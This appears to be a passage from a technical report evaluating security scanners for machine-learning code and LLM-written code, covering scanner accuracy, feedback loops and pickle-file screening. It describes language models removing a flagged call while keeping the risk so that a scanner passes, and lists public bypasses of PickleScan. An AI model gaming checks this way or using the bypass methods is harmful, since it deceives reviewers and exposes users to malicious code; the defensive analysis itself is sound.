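An assertion is a line such as `assert size > 0`, which stops the program if the condition is false. Bandit reports assertions because Python skips them in optimised mode, so a security check written as an assertion wouldn't run. In model code, assertions mostly check things like array dimensions. Skipping such a check might cause a confusing error, but it wouldn't usually give an attacker access.

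About half of Bandit's other findings, 10,097, concern hard-coded passwords. Many are probably false too, because Bandit flags text assigned to variables with names such as `password` or `token`. In web programming a token is often a secret that gives access to an account, but in a language model it is a small piece of text. Bandit therefore reports a harmless line like `pad_token = "padding"` as a hard-coded password.

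Another 3,803 findings are more relevant because they concern downloads from Hugging Face that don't name an exact version. The most common High-severity rule, about a setting in web templates, produced only 56 of the roughly 95,100 findings on Hugging Face, so each of Bandit's shell rules produced at most 56 High-severity findings there.

Semgrep's most common finding comes from the NumPy rule, which Trail of Bits categorises as "performance", not security. The rule's message is to avoid mixing the two libraries "for efficiency and proper ONNX loading" (ONNX is a file format for models). Siddiq and colleagues still count these findings in their security results.

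This also affects the study's statement that unsafe deserialisation accounts for 65% of Semgrep's findings on Hugging Face. The 65% is 1,737 of about 2,650 findings, and 2,650 is almost exactly the number left after removing the NumPy warnings. With those warnings included, deserialisation makes up about 38% of Semgrep's findings.

The remaining Semgrep findings are the most closely related to the dangers this report covers. A rule about pickle in PyTorch produced 1,557. Trail of Bits' *Secure your machine learning with Semgrep* (2022) explains that a similar rule exists because some PyTorch functions depend on pickle, and developers who call them may not realise it. These rules list such functions by name, so they catch some cases that Bandit misses because a library makes the dangerous call internally.

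A further 494 findings came from *eval-detected*. Even if each were in a different repository, they would cover only 1.3% of the repositories with custom code on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues describe injection and deserialisation vulnerabilities as "widespread", particularly on Hugging Face and PyTorch Hub. That seems too strong for `eval` on Hugging Face.

CodeQL's most common finding, with 34,132 instances, is code that could reveal a secret through its timing. If a program compares a password with a guess one character at a time, it takes slightly longer when the first few characters are right, so an attacker who measures many response times may be able to work out the password. Model code seems unlikely to do this so often. The word "token" may be triggering this rule too, though Siddiq and colleagues don't examine the cause.

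The rule appears only in GitHub's longer list, *CWE coverage for Python*, and not in the standard query sets listed in its *CodeQL query help for Python*. If the same was true of the version in the study, a developer using a standard set would have seen almost none of CodeQL's findings, and the 5.16% figure would largely reflect the researchers' choice of queries.

CodeQL reported code injection at most 26 times on Hugging Face, because code injection isn't among its three largest classes of weakness there and the third largest has 26 findings. Semgrep, by comparison, gave 494 warnings about `eval`. The example above suggests that CodeQL reports fewer because model code rarely handles web requests itself, which usually leaves CodeQL with no source to start from.

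Which tool is closer to the truth depends on who supplies the text. If a model's code passes a value from its own settings file to `eval`, Semgrep flags the call. But the file and the code have the same author, and a user who sets `trust_remote_code=True` already lets that author run anything, so the `eval` adds no danger. It would be dangerous if the text came from somebody else, such as a visitor to a public chatbot that uses the model.

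Siddiq and colleagues report no manual check of these warnings, so the study shows what the tools flag but not how often the warnings are correct. They defend the results by citing their earlier study, which found a precision of 90.79% for Bandit on different code. Nearly all of the 74,298 assertion warnings here are probably accurate, but they have little to do with running an outsider's code.

The paper doesn't report how many repositories more than one tool flagged. The share of Hugging Face repositories flagged by at least one tool could therefore be anywhere from 7.7%, if the tools overlapped as much as possible, to about 17.5%, if they didn't overlap at all.

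### Searching for known malware

The analysers mainly look for risky programming. To look for malicious code, the researchers used YARA, a tool that searches files for known signatures. A YARA rule lists text, byte sequences or more flexible text patterns, with a condition such as "all of these are present". YARA doesn't need to parse Python, so it can search any kind of file, but its results depend on the quality of its signatures. The researchers collected 7,657 working rules from 25 public sources. Another 45 sources were too out of date to use.

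YARA flagged 2,562 repositories on Hugging Face, or 6.98%, which is again close to the other totals. But 24,778 of the matches, or 83%, were for the signature of JT, a file format for 3D engineering designs. A JT file isn't malware, and model repositories are unlikely to contain so many of them.

Accidental matches are a more plausible explanation. The UK National Archives identifies JT files by the word "Version" at the start, followed a few bytes later by "JT". A looser rule that checked little more than the first word would match many ordinary text files. Siddiq and colleagues don't say what the matching files contained.

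The next most common signatures were for VirtualBox and QEMU, two programs that run a simulated computer inside a real one. Malware sometimes checks for them because security researchers use them to study it, but ordinary software can have reasons to check too. Each signature matched 1,260 times, which suggests the same files triggered both. The study's conclusion refers to such matches as "malicious code", but its results section says, more accurately, that they don't confirm malicious behaviour.

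The researchers also tried four scanners associated with Hugging Face's screening of uploads: ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit. None reported anything in the code that runs when a model is loaded. The scanners mainly inspect saved model files for hidden commands, but this code is in ordinary Python files next to the weights. PickleScan can therefore correctly report that a model's pickle file is clean without having examined the model's Python code.

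## Code written by language models, checked before it runs

Siddiq and colleagues scanned code that people had already published. A scanner can also check code while a language model is still writing it, when the code is easy to change. If the scanner reports a problem, the model revises the code or the application warns the user.

The value of this loop depends on what the model does with the warning. Suppose somebody asks for a function that works out sums typed by a website's visitors, such as `2 * (3 + 4)`, and the model writes:

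```python
def calculate(text):
    return eval(text)
```

Bandit flags the call, and rightly so, since a visitor could type any Python expression. The model might then respond in several ways:

| Revision | Warning gone? | Works? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small parser that accepts only numbers, brackets and basic arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `ast.literal_eval(text)` | Yes | No | Yes |
| Another function that runs Python code but isn't on the list | Yes | Yes | No |
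| No change | No | Yes | No |

The second revision uses `ast.literal_eval`, as Bandit's message recommends. This suits a program that reads lists or numbers, but `ast.literal_eval` can't multiply, so it raises an error here. A second scan finds no issues in any of the first three revisions.

### CodeShield and the Claude Code plugin

Meta released CodeShield alongside its Llama 3 language models and has since made it part of LlamaFirewall, a set of protections for AI agents. According to Meta's *CodeShield*, the tool combines Semgrep rules with simpler text patterns and covers more than 50 types of weakness in eight programming languages. A first layer scans the code in under 100 milliseconds. If it finds something suspicious, a more thorough second layer takes about 300 milliseconds. In Meta's own systems, about 90% of inputs need only the first layer. Because the second layer scans only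 code that the first has flagged, it can correct false alarms but can't catch weaknesses that the first layer missed.

The application that uses CodeShield decides whether to block the code or show a warning. The tool flags poor coding habits as well as exploitable flaws, according to its PyPI description page, *CodeShield*. In Meta's *CodeShield Scanner Tutorial*, the scanner returns a decision to block a function that stores passwords with MD5, an outdated method of scrambling them, although all three findings have the severity "warning".

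There are two published measurements of CodeShield's errors. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta's researchers labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand and found that CodeShield's detector had a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. *STELP* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports worse results: CodeShield blocked 68% of malicious samples and allowed 93% of harmless ones. At those rates, if one program in 100 were malicious, only about 9% of the programs CodeShield blocked would be malicious.

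The results of the two tests are compatible, because Meta looked for careless code and the other test used malicious code. Both teams had a tool to promote. Meta's *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components* lists CodeShield as the only protection against accidental flaws, but lists two other scanners alongside it for malicious code that an attacker gets into a program through prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that the agent reads).

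The second example is security-guidance, a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* explains that each time Claude edits a file, the plugin searches the new text for risky patterns, including `eval(`, `os.system` and `pickle` in Python. The plugin also looks for similar functions in JavaScript, and for any edit to the workflow files that can grant permissions over a repository. According to its readme, *security-guidance*, a version for another agent has 25 rules copied from Anthropic's list, including ones for `shell=True` and for unsafe use of PyTorch's loading function.

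When the plugin finds a match, it adds a warning to the text that Claude reads before its next step, but it never blocks the edit. Anthropic's *Security Guidance*, the plugin's listing, shows 241,800 installs. It describes the check as running before the edit, while the documentation describes it as running after, but the edit goes ahead in both descriptions.

The plugin gives each warning only once per file in a session, to avoid filling the conversation with repeats. If Claude writes a harmless `eval("2 + 3")` and later adds an `eval` of a visitor's text to the same file, the pattern check does not warn again.

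Matching text is also less precise than matching a syntax tree. The pickle rule, for example, had been reacting to the word "pickle" in ordinary prose. In May 2026 a user, wcvessels (2026), published a patch in *security_reminder_hook.py* that restricts the rule to Python files.

Two slower model-based checks follow. When Claude finishes a reply, a separate Claude model with a fresh context reviews everything that changed. When Claude commits or pushes code, another review also reads the surrounding files, including the functions that call the new code. This could in principle catch the helper function that Bandit missed because the untrusted text came from another file. Anthropic says the extra context keeps false positives low but doesn't give a rate. These reviews don't block anything either.

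### What a clean scan leaves behind

To find out what scanners miss, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026), in *Beyond Static Guarantees*, tried to attack programs that had passed. They collected 1,355 Python samples from three sets of security tests and scanned them with Bandit and Semgrep. The scanners flagged 701 samples and passed 654.

An AI agent then read the 654 clean files and flagged 394 suspected weaknesses in 235 of them. A second agent wrote attacks for each one and ran them in isolated containers without network access. The researchers repeated this five times and counted a weakness as confirmed if at least three runs demonstrated it.

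They confirmed 120 weaknesses in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed. Including files with only partial evidence raises the total to 95 files, or 14.5%.

The confirmed weaknesses included 27 cases of uncontrolled use of memory or other resources, 29 of random numbers that an attacker might predict, nine of weak protection for stored passwords, and seven that let a user reach files outside the intended folder. The first agent also flagged possible code injection in some files, but the second confirmed none of those cases.

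So most of the measured gap concerns dangers that can't be found by searching for a function name. For example, `[0] * size` creates a list of zeros, which is ordinary Python but dangerous if a stranger can set `size` to ten billion. A rule that flagged every multiplication would be useless. The study is much weaker evidence that scanners miss calls such as `eval`, which are easy to find by name unless someone has hidden them.

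The 12.7% is also a poor estimate for everyday code from a coding assistant. RedCode, a collection of risky programs for testing agents, supplied 106 of the 120 confirmed cases. CyberNative, the only one of the three collections that consists of code written by language models, supplied 12. In SecurityEval, a hand-curated set of programming tasks, the agents confirmed two of 37 suspicions.

Both agents used the same small model, gpt-5.4-nano, and no human expert checked the verdicts. The second agent confirmed all 29 of the first agent's suspicions about random numbers, but it often only had to show that Python's ordinary random-number generator isn't designed for secrets, which both agents could tell from the source code. The second agent never attacked the 419 files in which the first suspected nothing, so some of those may also be exploitable.

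### Fewer warnings, but often no safer

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested feeding static analysis results back to the model. In one method, called Steering, Semgrep runs after each line that the model writes. If Semgrep reports a problem, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the warning and a recommended fix to the prompt, and lets the model continue. The prompt also includes an instruction to follow the recommended fix only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

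The researchers judged security separately from the scanner's warnings, using attacks, security tests or an AI judge, depending on the benchmark. The benchmark most favourable to scanner feedback was RiskyPy, whose 73 tasks were chosen because scanners flag typical solutions to them. These are the results there without and with Steering, as shares of all tasks:

| Model | Works, no warnings | Works and is secure | Works |
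|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 10.0% → 57.1% | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.2% → 44.3% | 34.7% → 30.6% | 82.6% → 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 17.8% → 39.7% | 31.5% → 28.8% | 72.6% → 57.5% |

Steering more than doubled every model's success rate in the first column. But only DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the strongest and newest of the three, produced more programs that were both working and secure. The two Qwen models produced slightly fewer, which could be due to chance. All three models produced fewer working programs.

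Other forms of scanner feedback gave similar results. Across four methods and three models, the share of working programs without warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share of working, secure programs rose significantly in only two of them, both with DeepSeek. A company that evaluated its feedback loop by counting scanner warnings would therefore greatly overestimate the benefit.

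DeepSeek's gain of 12 percentage points is evidence that feedback can help, but security scores on RiskyPy depend on the AI judge, and the standard is somewhat subjective. Two human experts who labelled 50 programs agreed on only 33. The judge agreed with each expert slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other.

DeepSeek also did almost as well without a scanner. When it repeatedly criticised and revised its own code, 63.5% of its programs worked and were secure, compared with 64.4% under Steering. But self-criticism used 18.3 times as many output tokens as writing the code once, while Steering used 1.7 times as many. The scanner therefore mainly reduced the number of tokens needed for the improvement. Steering was still slower than ordinary generation, because restarting the model and scanning every line raised the time per program from about two seconds to 19.

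On a second benchmark, SecEvalPlus, between 62% and 87% of the working programs failed a security test. Bandit and Semgrep flagged only 4% to 6% of those insecure programs, so the scanners provided little feedback for fixing them. No method significantly improved the results.

### When the warning is wrong

A person can ignore a warning they know is mistaken, but Lunghi and colleagues found that models often don't ignore mistaken warnings, even when the prompt allows them to.

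In the third benchmark, BaxBench, the model has to write web applications that run in a container and accept connections from outside it, so they must listen on the address `0.0.0.0`. A Semgrep rule flags that address because it can expose a server to more of the network than the developer intended. In 79 of the 83 cases where the original application worked and this rule interrupted the model, the model removed the required address. The application then typically accepted connections only from inside the container, so users could not reach it.

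With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that both worked and resisted attack fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share that the researchers could attack also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, which can look like a security improvement, but the share that worked fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

For this reason, a tool that only warns can still do damage if a model reads the warnings. Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out rules that conflict with the task before the model sees them. The models they tested didn't include Claude, and wrote single files without tools to run or test them, so the Claude Code plugin may cause this problem less often. The models also didn't follow every warning. When tasks required a program to fetch a web address supplied by the user, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases.

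### Removing the call and keeping the risk

A common objection to these loops is that a model told to satisfy a scanner may remove the listed call and keep the danger, as in the third revision of the calculator. The gap between warnings and security on RiskyPy seems to support this, though much of it can also be explained by false alarms. Between 39% and 52% of the working programs that the scanners flagged there were already secure. Rewriting one of those to remove the warning lowers the number of warnings without making the program safer or hiding a danger.

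The results for individual rules are more useful. Lunghi and colleagues compared each program written under Steering with the same model's original. The next table shows the results for the dangerous calls most relevant here, with repeated runs counted separately.

| Rule and model | Cases | Fixed | Broken | Warning gone, still insecure | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `eval`, DeepSeek | 33 | 21 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
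| `eval`, Qwen2.5-72B | 63 | 2 | 23 | 1 | 37 |
| pickle, DeepSeek | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| pickle, Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| `shell=True`, DeepSeek | 45 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 33 |
| `shell=True`, Qwen2.5-72B | 48 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 44 |

"Other" includes programs where the warning remained and programs that were already secure or already broken.

Models sometimes remove the warning without making the program secure, but only in a minority of cases. DeepSeek did this in six of its 33 `eval` cases and properly fixed 21. The true number may be lower than six, because the count also includes any program where the model fixed the `eval` but left an unrelated weakness. Across all rules, the warning disappeared but the program stayed insecure in 28 of DeepSeek's 354 cases, or 8%. Qwen2.5-72B's larger problem was that it removed `eval` without building a working replacement.

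Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, studied a related case in which the prompt simply asked for secure code and the models never saw a scanner's report. They gave 424 security-sensitive tasks from CyberNative to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-8B, both now old models, with five different prompts, and scanned the code with Bandit and CodeQL.

With the plainest prompt, GPT-4o gave no usable code for 338 of the 424 tasks, mostly because it refused. A more structured prompt that asked only for code reduced that number to 44. Comparing raw numbers of flagged programs would therefore have made the structured prompt look dangerous merely because the model answered more often.

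Among the structured prompts, asking for security made only a modest difference to how many programs the scanners flagged. For GPT-4o, the share of programs flagged fell from 76.3% with the basic prompt to 72.0% with the prompt that warned of malicious users. High-severity findings fell from 20.8% to 13.6% of Bandit's total, while low-severity findings rose from 32.0% to 43.5%. Code injection fell from 10.1% to 4.1% of all findings, and shell command injection rose from 43.9% to 49.7%. Llama's severity levels showed no clear trend.

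Urmi and colleagues conclude that the prompts mainly redistributed risk and did not reduce it. That may be too pessimistic, because Bandit can produce the same pattern when a model makes a genuine improvement. Consider two ways to list a folder whose name comes from a user:

```python
os.system("ls " + folder)
subprocess.run(["ls", folder])
```

Bandit gives the first line one High warning. The second line is safer because it doesn't use a shell, but it gets three Low warnings, like the `date` command in the earlier Bandit example. Bandit classifies all four warnings as shell command injection, so the safer program has more findings of that type. The study doesn't establish how often this happened, but warning counts can understate or overstate progress.

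The researchers also read some of the programs that neither scanner had flagged. They found interactive consoles that let a user run any Python code without calling `eval` or `exec` by name. These consoles are the clearest example of risk without a listed call, although the researchers don't report how many they found. The models didn't have to pass a scanner, so these programs don't show that a person or model was trying to evade one.

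With the basic structured prompt, GPT-4o changed or removed a dangerous construct that the task had explicitly requested in three of a sample of 15 hand-checked tasks. With the security prompts, it did so in nine or ten. Some of these changes were sensible, such as parsing an expression instead of passing it to `eval`. Such changes are a problem mainly if the person needed the original behaviour and the model didn't mention the change.

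### Asking a model to judge the warning

Many of these difficulties arise because a pattern list can't tell whether a flagged call is dangerous in context, which a language model can at least try to judge. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Command Injection Vulnerability Analysis in Python* (2025) compares four models with Bandit on 190 functions from six popular projects, including Django and PyTorch. The researchers could test 188 of the functions and considered 82 of them vulnerable. The precision and recall below are calculated from the study's counts, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

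| Reviewer | Vulnerable functions found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 67 | 31 | 68.4% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56 | 26 | 68.3% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 63 | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73 | 81 | 47.4% | 89.0% |
| Bandit | 81 | 103 | 44.0% | 98.8% |
| Flagging every function | 82 | 106 | 43.6% | 100% |

Bandit did hardly better than flagging everything, because the researchers chose only functions that contained at least one of 26 listed calls, such as `eval`, `os.system` and `subprocess.run`. Its 98.8% recall is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on ordinary code, where a dangerous function may contain none of these names. The study instead measures how well a model can sort a scanner's warnings.

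By that standard, GPT-4 was useful but risky. It gave 70% fewer false alarms than Bandit but missed 15 vulnerable functions, while Bandit missed one. Nine of the 15 passed a list of arguments to the subprocess module, which GPT-4 usually labelled safe. This is often safe unless an outsider can choose the program or supply a harmful argument, so some of these misses may be debatable.

The models are also very old for this field, so the figures probably understate what a current model could do. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the newest of the four, DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) provide newer but less direct evidence. In their study, attacks confirmed 120 (30%) of the 394 suspected weaknesses that gpt-5.4-nano flagged. This is lower than GPT-4's precision of 68.4%, but gpt-5.4-nano had the harder task of finding weaknesses in files that two scanners had already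 passed.

### The case for cheap early warnings

The best argument for keeping the pattern list is that it takes little time and computation. In the same study, Bandit and Semgrep scanned all 1,355 files in 77 seconds without using a language model. The two agents needed almost 29 hours and 96 million tokens to examine the remaining 654 files. A check that takes a fraction of a second per file can run after every edit, when the model has just written the line and little other code depends on it.

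The benefit also depends on choosing suitable rules. The fix for one Semgrep rule is to replace Python's standard XML reader with a safer library that works in much the same way. With Steering, DeepSeek fixed 30 of 99 cases under this rule and broke two. Even Qwen2.5-72B fixed more cases (nine) than it broke (six). Removing `eval` usually means restructuring the surrounding code, and only DeepSeek, of the three models, fixed more of those programs than it broke. A team with a weaker model might do better to send `eval` warnings to a person.

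Revised code needs to be tested or read as well as scanned again. For the calculator, a test that checks that `2 * (3 + 4)` returns 14 would expose the broken version with `ast.literal_eval`. It would not expose the version that replaces `eval` with an equivalent that the scanner doesn't list, because that version also returns 14. To catch it, somebody has to read the new code or test it with input that a calculator should reject.

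## PickleScan and the screening of model files

Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL read source code, so they can't check pickled model files. The best known scanner for these files is PickleScan, a free tool that Hugging Face runs on the pickles its users upload.

Two surveys of how common pickle still is on Hugging Face appear to conflict. Kellas and colleagues (2025), who developed the safer pickle loader PickleBall, found pickle in 44.9% of popular models. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, found it in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3%.

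The two percentages differ mostly because they cover models of different ages. The 44.9% covers popular models from any year, including many from the time when pickle was the usual format for PyTorch models. The 9.3% covers only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New models therefore seem to use pickle much less often, but people still download the old ones. According to research cited in *PICKLEFUZZER* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026), monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion in the two years to March 2025. Even the newer repositories contain 9,544 pickle-based files, some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

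### A program for a stack machine

A pickle is a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python. The machine keeps its working values in a stack, and an instruction can put a value on top or take values off the top.

The following pickle is harmless. When a program loads it, Python calculates the square root of 16.

| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `GLOBAL 'math sqrt'` | Imports the `math` module and puts its function `sqrt` on the stack | `sqrt` |
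| `BININT1 16` | Puts the number 16 on top | `sqrt`, `16` |
| `TUPLE1` | Wraps the 16 in a list of arguments | `sqrt`, `(16,)` |
| `REDUCE` | Takes both items off, calls `sqrt(16)` and puts the result on the stack | `4.0` |
| `STOP` | Returns the top item to the program | Empty |

The program receives the number 4.0, as if the file had stored it. If the file had named `os.system` and supplied a command as the argument, the same five instructions would have run the command. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* therefore identifies the import instructions and `REDUCE` as the dangerous ones.

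A pickle stores a function's name but not its code. An attacker can get around this by naming `exec` and including Python code as a string.

Real model files are much longer, and most of their instructions build ordinary lists, dictionaries and arrays. According to Applegate and Kellas, the machine also has a numbered store, the memo, which lets a file reuse a value without rebuilding it. A second stack, the metastack, holds unfinished work while the machine builds a group of items.

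The instructions in a pickle file always run in order, without loops or branches. A scanner can therefore list every instruction that Python will execute, which isn't possible for most Python source code. But the list doesn't show what each imported function will do, so the scanner needs another way to decide which functions are dangerous.

### Three ways to sort the imports

PickleScan reads a pickle's instructions with pickletools, a Python module that displays them without executing them. It collects the name of every import and looks each one up in two lists. It classifies names on the safe list as innocuous, names on the unsafe list as dangerous, and names on neither list as suspicious.

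Hugging Face displays the imports next to the file and highlights any that look suspicious. It warns that the scan is "not 100% foolproof" and that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis.

PickleScan's PyPI description page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, shows a scan of a test model named `totally-harmless-model`. The scanner reports an `eval` import and counts one infected file and one dangerous name. It doesn't report the text the file passes to `eval`.

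ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, relies mainly on a denylist. According to Protect AI's *ModelScan*, the tool also reads other model formats, such as H5. Fickling, from Trail of Bits, uses an allowlist. If `math.sqrt` were on none of the three tools' lists, ModelScan would pass the example file, PickleScan would label it suspicious and Fickling would flag it.

Fickling can also translate a pickle into readable Python, which for the example would be something like `result = sqrt(16)`. According to PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool simulates the stack machine without calling the imported functions, so it is safe to use on a malicious file.

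Early versions of Fickling gave little assurance that a file was safe. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021), the tool finds nothing wrong with a simple list but warns that "the pickle file may still be unsafe".

The company was more confident about a later allowlist for machine-learning files. To build it, the developers examined the imports in 3,000 pickles from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and found that most files used the same few. They kept only functions that can't run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or load another pickle. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones in the developers' own test. The developers had made the malicious files by inserting harmful code into clean ones.

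Qin and colleagues got almost the opposite result for clean files, with Fickling flagging 99.6% of the harmless models in their first test. They attribute this to a default allowlist that permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. Trail of Bits describes a much larger list. One Fickling mode checks each import against the machine-learning list while a model loads, and another runs a general safety check on any pickle. The two tests probably used different modes. Anyone planning to use Fickling should therefore first test the mode they intend to run on files they already trust.

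### How dangerous files got past the scanners

Researchers have found many ways to make PickleScan pass a malicious file or rate it as less dangerous than it is. The flaws below all appear in public advisories and have fixes.

The simplest flaw is a gap in PickleScan's list of dangerous functions, which developers fix by adding the missing names. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-71366* (2026) describes a PyTorch function that could run an attacker's code but that PickleScan didn't recognise as dangerous. GitLab's *GHSA-84r2-jw7c-4r5q* classifies another flaw as an "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs".

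Security companies disagree about whether this is good enough. Trail of Bits argues that a complete denylist is impossible in practice because it would have to cover virtually every Python library. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) defends denylists that a research team keeps up to date, arguing that a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch it off. JFrog sells such a service, but the 99.6% figure for Fickling suggests its concern about allowlists is reasonable.

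A scanner can also misclassify an import from a listed package if it matches names too exactly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025) describes how PickleScan compared only full module names, so when a file imported something from a module inside a package listed as dangerous, PickleScan rated the import only suspicious. Bandit's wildcards avoid this problem.

Two later flaws also let files bypass entries already on the list. OSV's *CVE-2026-53874* (2026) describes how an attacker could hide calls to `eval` behind another function, and AhnLab's *Picklescan Security Update Advisory (CVE-2026-53873)* describes a way to bypass the entry for a Python tool for measuring speed.

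In other cases the scanner never examined the dangerous instructions, so the list made no difference. PickleScan used to rely on a file's extension to decide how to read it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10155* (2025) explains that if an ordinary pickle had an extension associated with PyTorch, the scan ended in an error. PyTorch recognises files by their contents, so it still loaded the file. GitLab's *CVE-2025-1889* (2025) describes a similar mistake with files inside an archive.

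Scanners and loaders can also read the same file differently. In CVE-2025-10156, one of the flaws that JFrog reported, PickleScan stopped with an error on archives with wrong checksums, while PyTorch ignored the checksums and loaded the model. A parsing mistake described in GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025) also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's own scanner. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788*, the fix was to make one loop run for one more step.

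GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026) describes a more recent example, in which PickleScan and PyTorch used different methods to read a number that identifies the file type. Snyk's *Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs* (2026) lists PickleScan 1.0.3 as the first safe release.

The next table lists these flaws with the PickleScan releases that fixed them. The dates come from piwheels' *picklescan*.

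| Kind of failure | Advisory | Fixed in | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function missing from the list | CVE-2025-71366 | 0.0.28 | 22 August 2025 |
| | GHSA-84r2-jw7c-4r5q | 0.0.33 | 26 December 2025 |
| Name matched too exactly | CVE-2025-10157 | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 |
| Another way around a listed name | CVE-2026-53874 | 1.0.1 | 2 February 2026 |
| | CVE-2026-53873 | 1.0.4 | 2 March 2026 |
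| File judged by its extension | CVE-2025-1889 | 0.0.22 | 6 March 2025 |
| | CVE-2025-10155 | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 |
| File read differently from the loader | GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr | 0.0.27 | 10 August 2025 |
| | CVE-2025-10156 | 0.0.31 | 8 September 2025 |
| | GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2 | 1.0.3 | 16 February 2026 |

PickleScan had 19 releases between 6 March 2025 and 2 March 2026, so a clean result from a copy a few months old may be much less reliable than one from the current version. Advisories continued to appear in 2026, but some describe old flaws. For example, INCIBE published CVE-2025-71366 in July 2026, more than ten months after the fix.

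PickleScan has also missed at least two real attacks. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that had escaped detection, probably because of an unusual compression format. PickleScan also had trouble with broken pickles, because it checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous imports. Python executes each instruction as it reads it, so it may already have run the harmful ones by the time it reaches the broken part.

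Fickling's allowlist has failed too. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026) explains that one of Fickling's checks marked every import as already reported, so the allowlist check skipped them all. The general safety check could then rate a file as likely safe even if it imported a dangerous function missing from Fickling's separate denylist. Versions up to 0.1.11 have this flaw, and 0.1.12 fixes it. A test with a few harmless imports that were not on the allowlist would have exposed the mistake.

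### Three readers for one format

Scanners and loaders often disagree about pickles because the format has no official specification. Python includes three programs that read it: a loader written in Python, a faster loader written in C, and pickletools. PickleScan and ModelScan depend on pickletools, while the program that opens the model uses one of the loaders.

Applegate and Kellas built PickleFuzzer to find differences between the three. It generates a random but valid pickle, usually of no more than 20 instructions, and gives it to each program. It then checks whether only some of them raise an error. For the two loaders, it also compares what is left in the stack, the metastack and the memo.

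A week of testing with PickleFuzzer produced more than 42 million pickles that caused a disagreement about errors. Almost all were repeats, and the researchers reduced them, along with some differences in stored values, to 13 distinct discrepancies. A shorter run with larger inputs found one more. PickleFuzzer found all 14 within the first ten minutes of a run. A researcher who read the code for about 60 hours also found 14, but only ten matched PickleFuzzer's, so each method missed four that the other found.

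Four of the discrepancies PickleFuzzer found could help an attacker, because pickletools raised an error on a file that at least one loader accepted. Python's developers had fixed three of the four by the time the study appeared.

The researchers used one of the fixed discrepancies to test PickleScan with a file that ran a command when Python loaded it. PickleScan printed an error message, followed by a summary with zero scanned files, zero infected files and zero dangerous names. A careful reader would notice that it hadn't scanned anything, but an automatic gate that checked only for "Infected files: 0" would let the file through.

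PickleScan does distinguish these cases in its exit code, which is 0 if the scan found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. JFrog recommends removing any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have stopped the file in Applegate and Kellas's test and any other file that evades detection by causing an error. It doesn't help if the scanner finishes normally but has the wrong names on its list.

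### When a scanner gives no answer

How practical the rule is depends on how often the scanner fails on ordinary files. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) measured this for ModelScan, Fickling and ModelAudit, but not for PickleScan. The study used 145 groups of related test files, of which 70 were malicious, 65 harmless and ten deliberately broken. The next table leaves out the broken files.

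| Scanner | Malicious groups flagged | Harmless groups flagged | Groups without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 22 of 70 | 0 of 65 | 68 |
| Fickling | 60 of 70 | 50 of 65 | 25 |
| ModelAudit | 70 of 70 | 60 of 65 | 0 |

ModelScan was right every time it reached a verdict, so its precision and recall were both 100% by the usual calculation. But it reached a verdict on only about half of the groups, and it gave none for 48 of the 70 malicious ones. A company that treated "no verdict" as "clean" would have let all 48 through.

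Fickling and ModelAudit both flagged those 48 groups, but Fickling flagged every labelled group on which it gave a verdict, harmless or not, and ModelAudit flagged all but five. Lan and colleagues present the two scanners as a way to recover from ModelScan's failures, though flagging every file would have recovered the same 48 groups.

The harmless files were probably harder to classify than typical models, because most false alarms came from files that rebuild custom objects in unusual ways. All the files were also synthetic. The study is therefore better evidence that scanners can fail silently than of how often they do so on real models.

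Qin and colleagues tested real models and found fewer failures. PickleScan finished scanning 98.3% of their 1,051 files, Fickling 98.9% and ModelScan 79.3%. Rejecting every file whose scan failed would therefore block about 2% of the files with PickleScan, but about a fifth with ModelScan.

### False alarms on popular models

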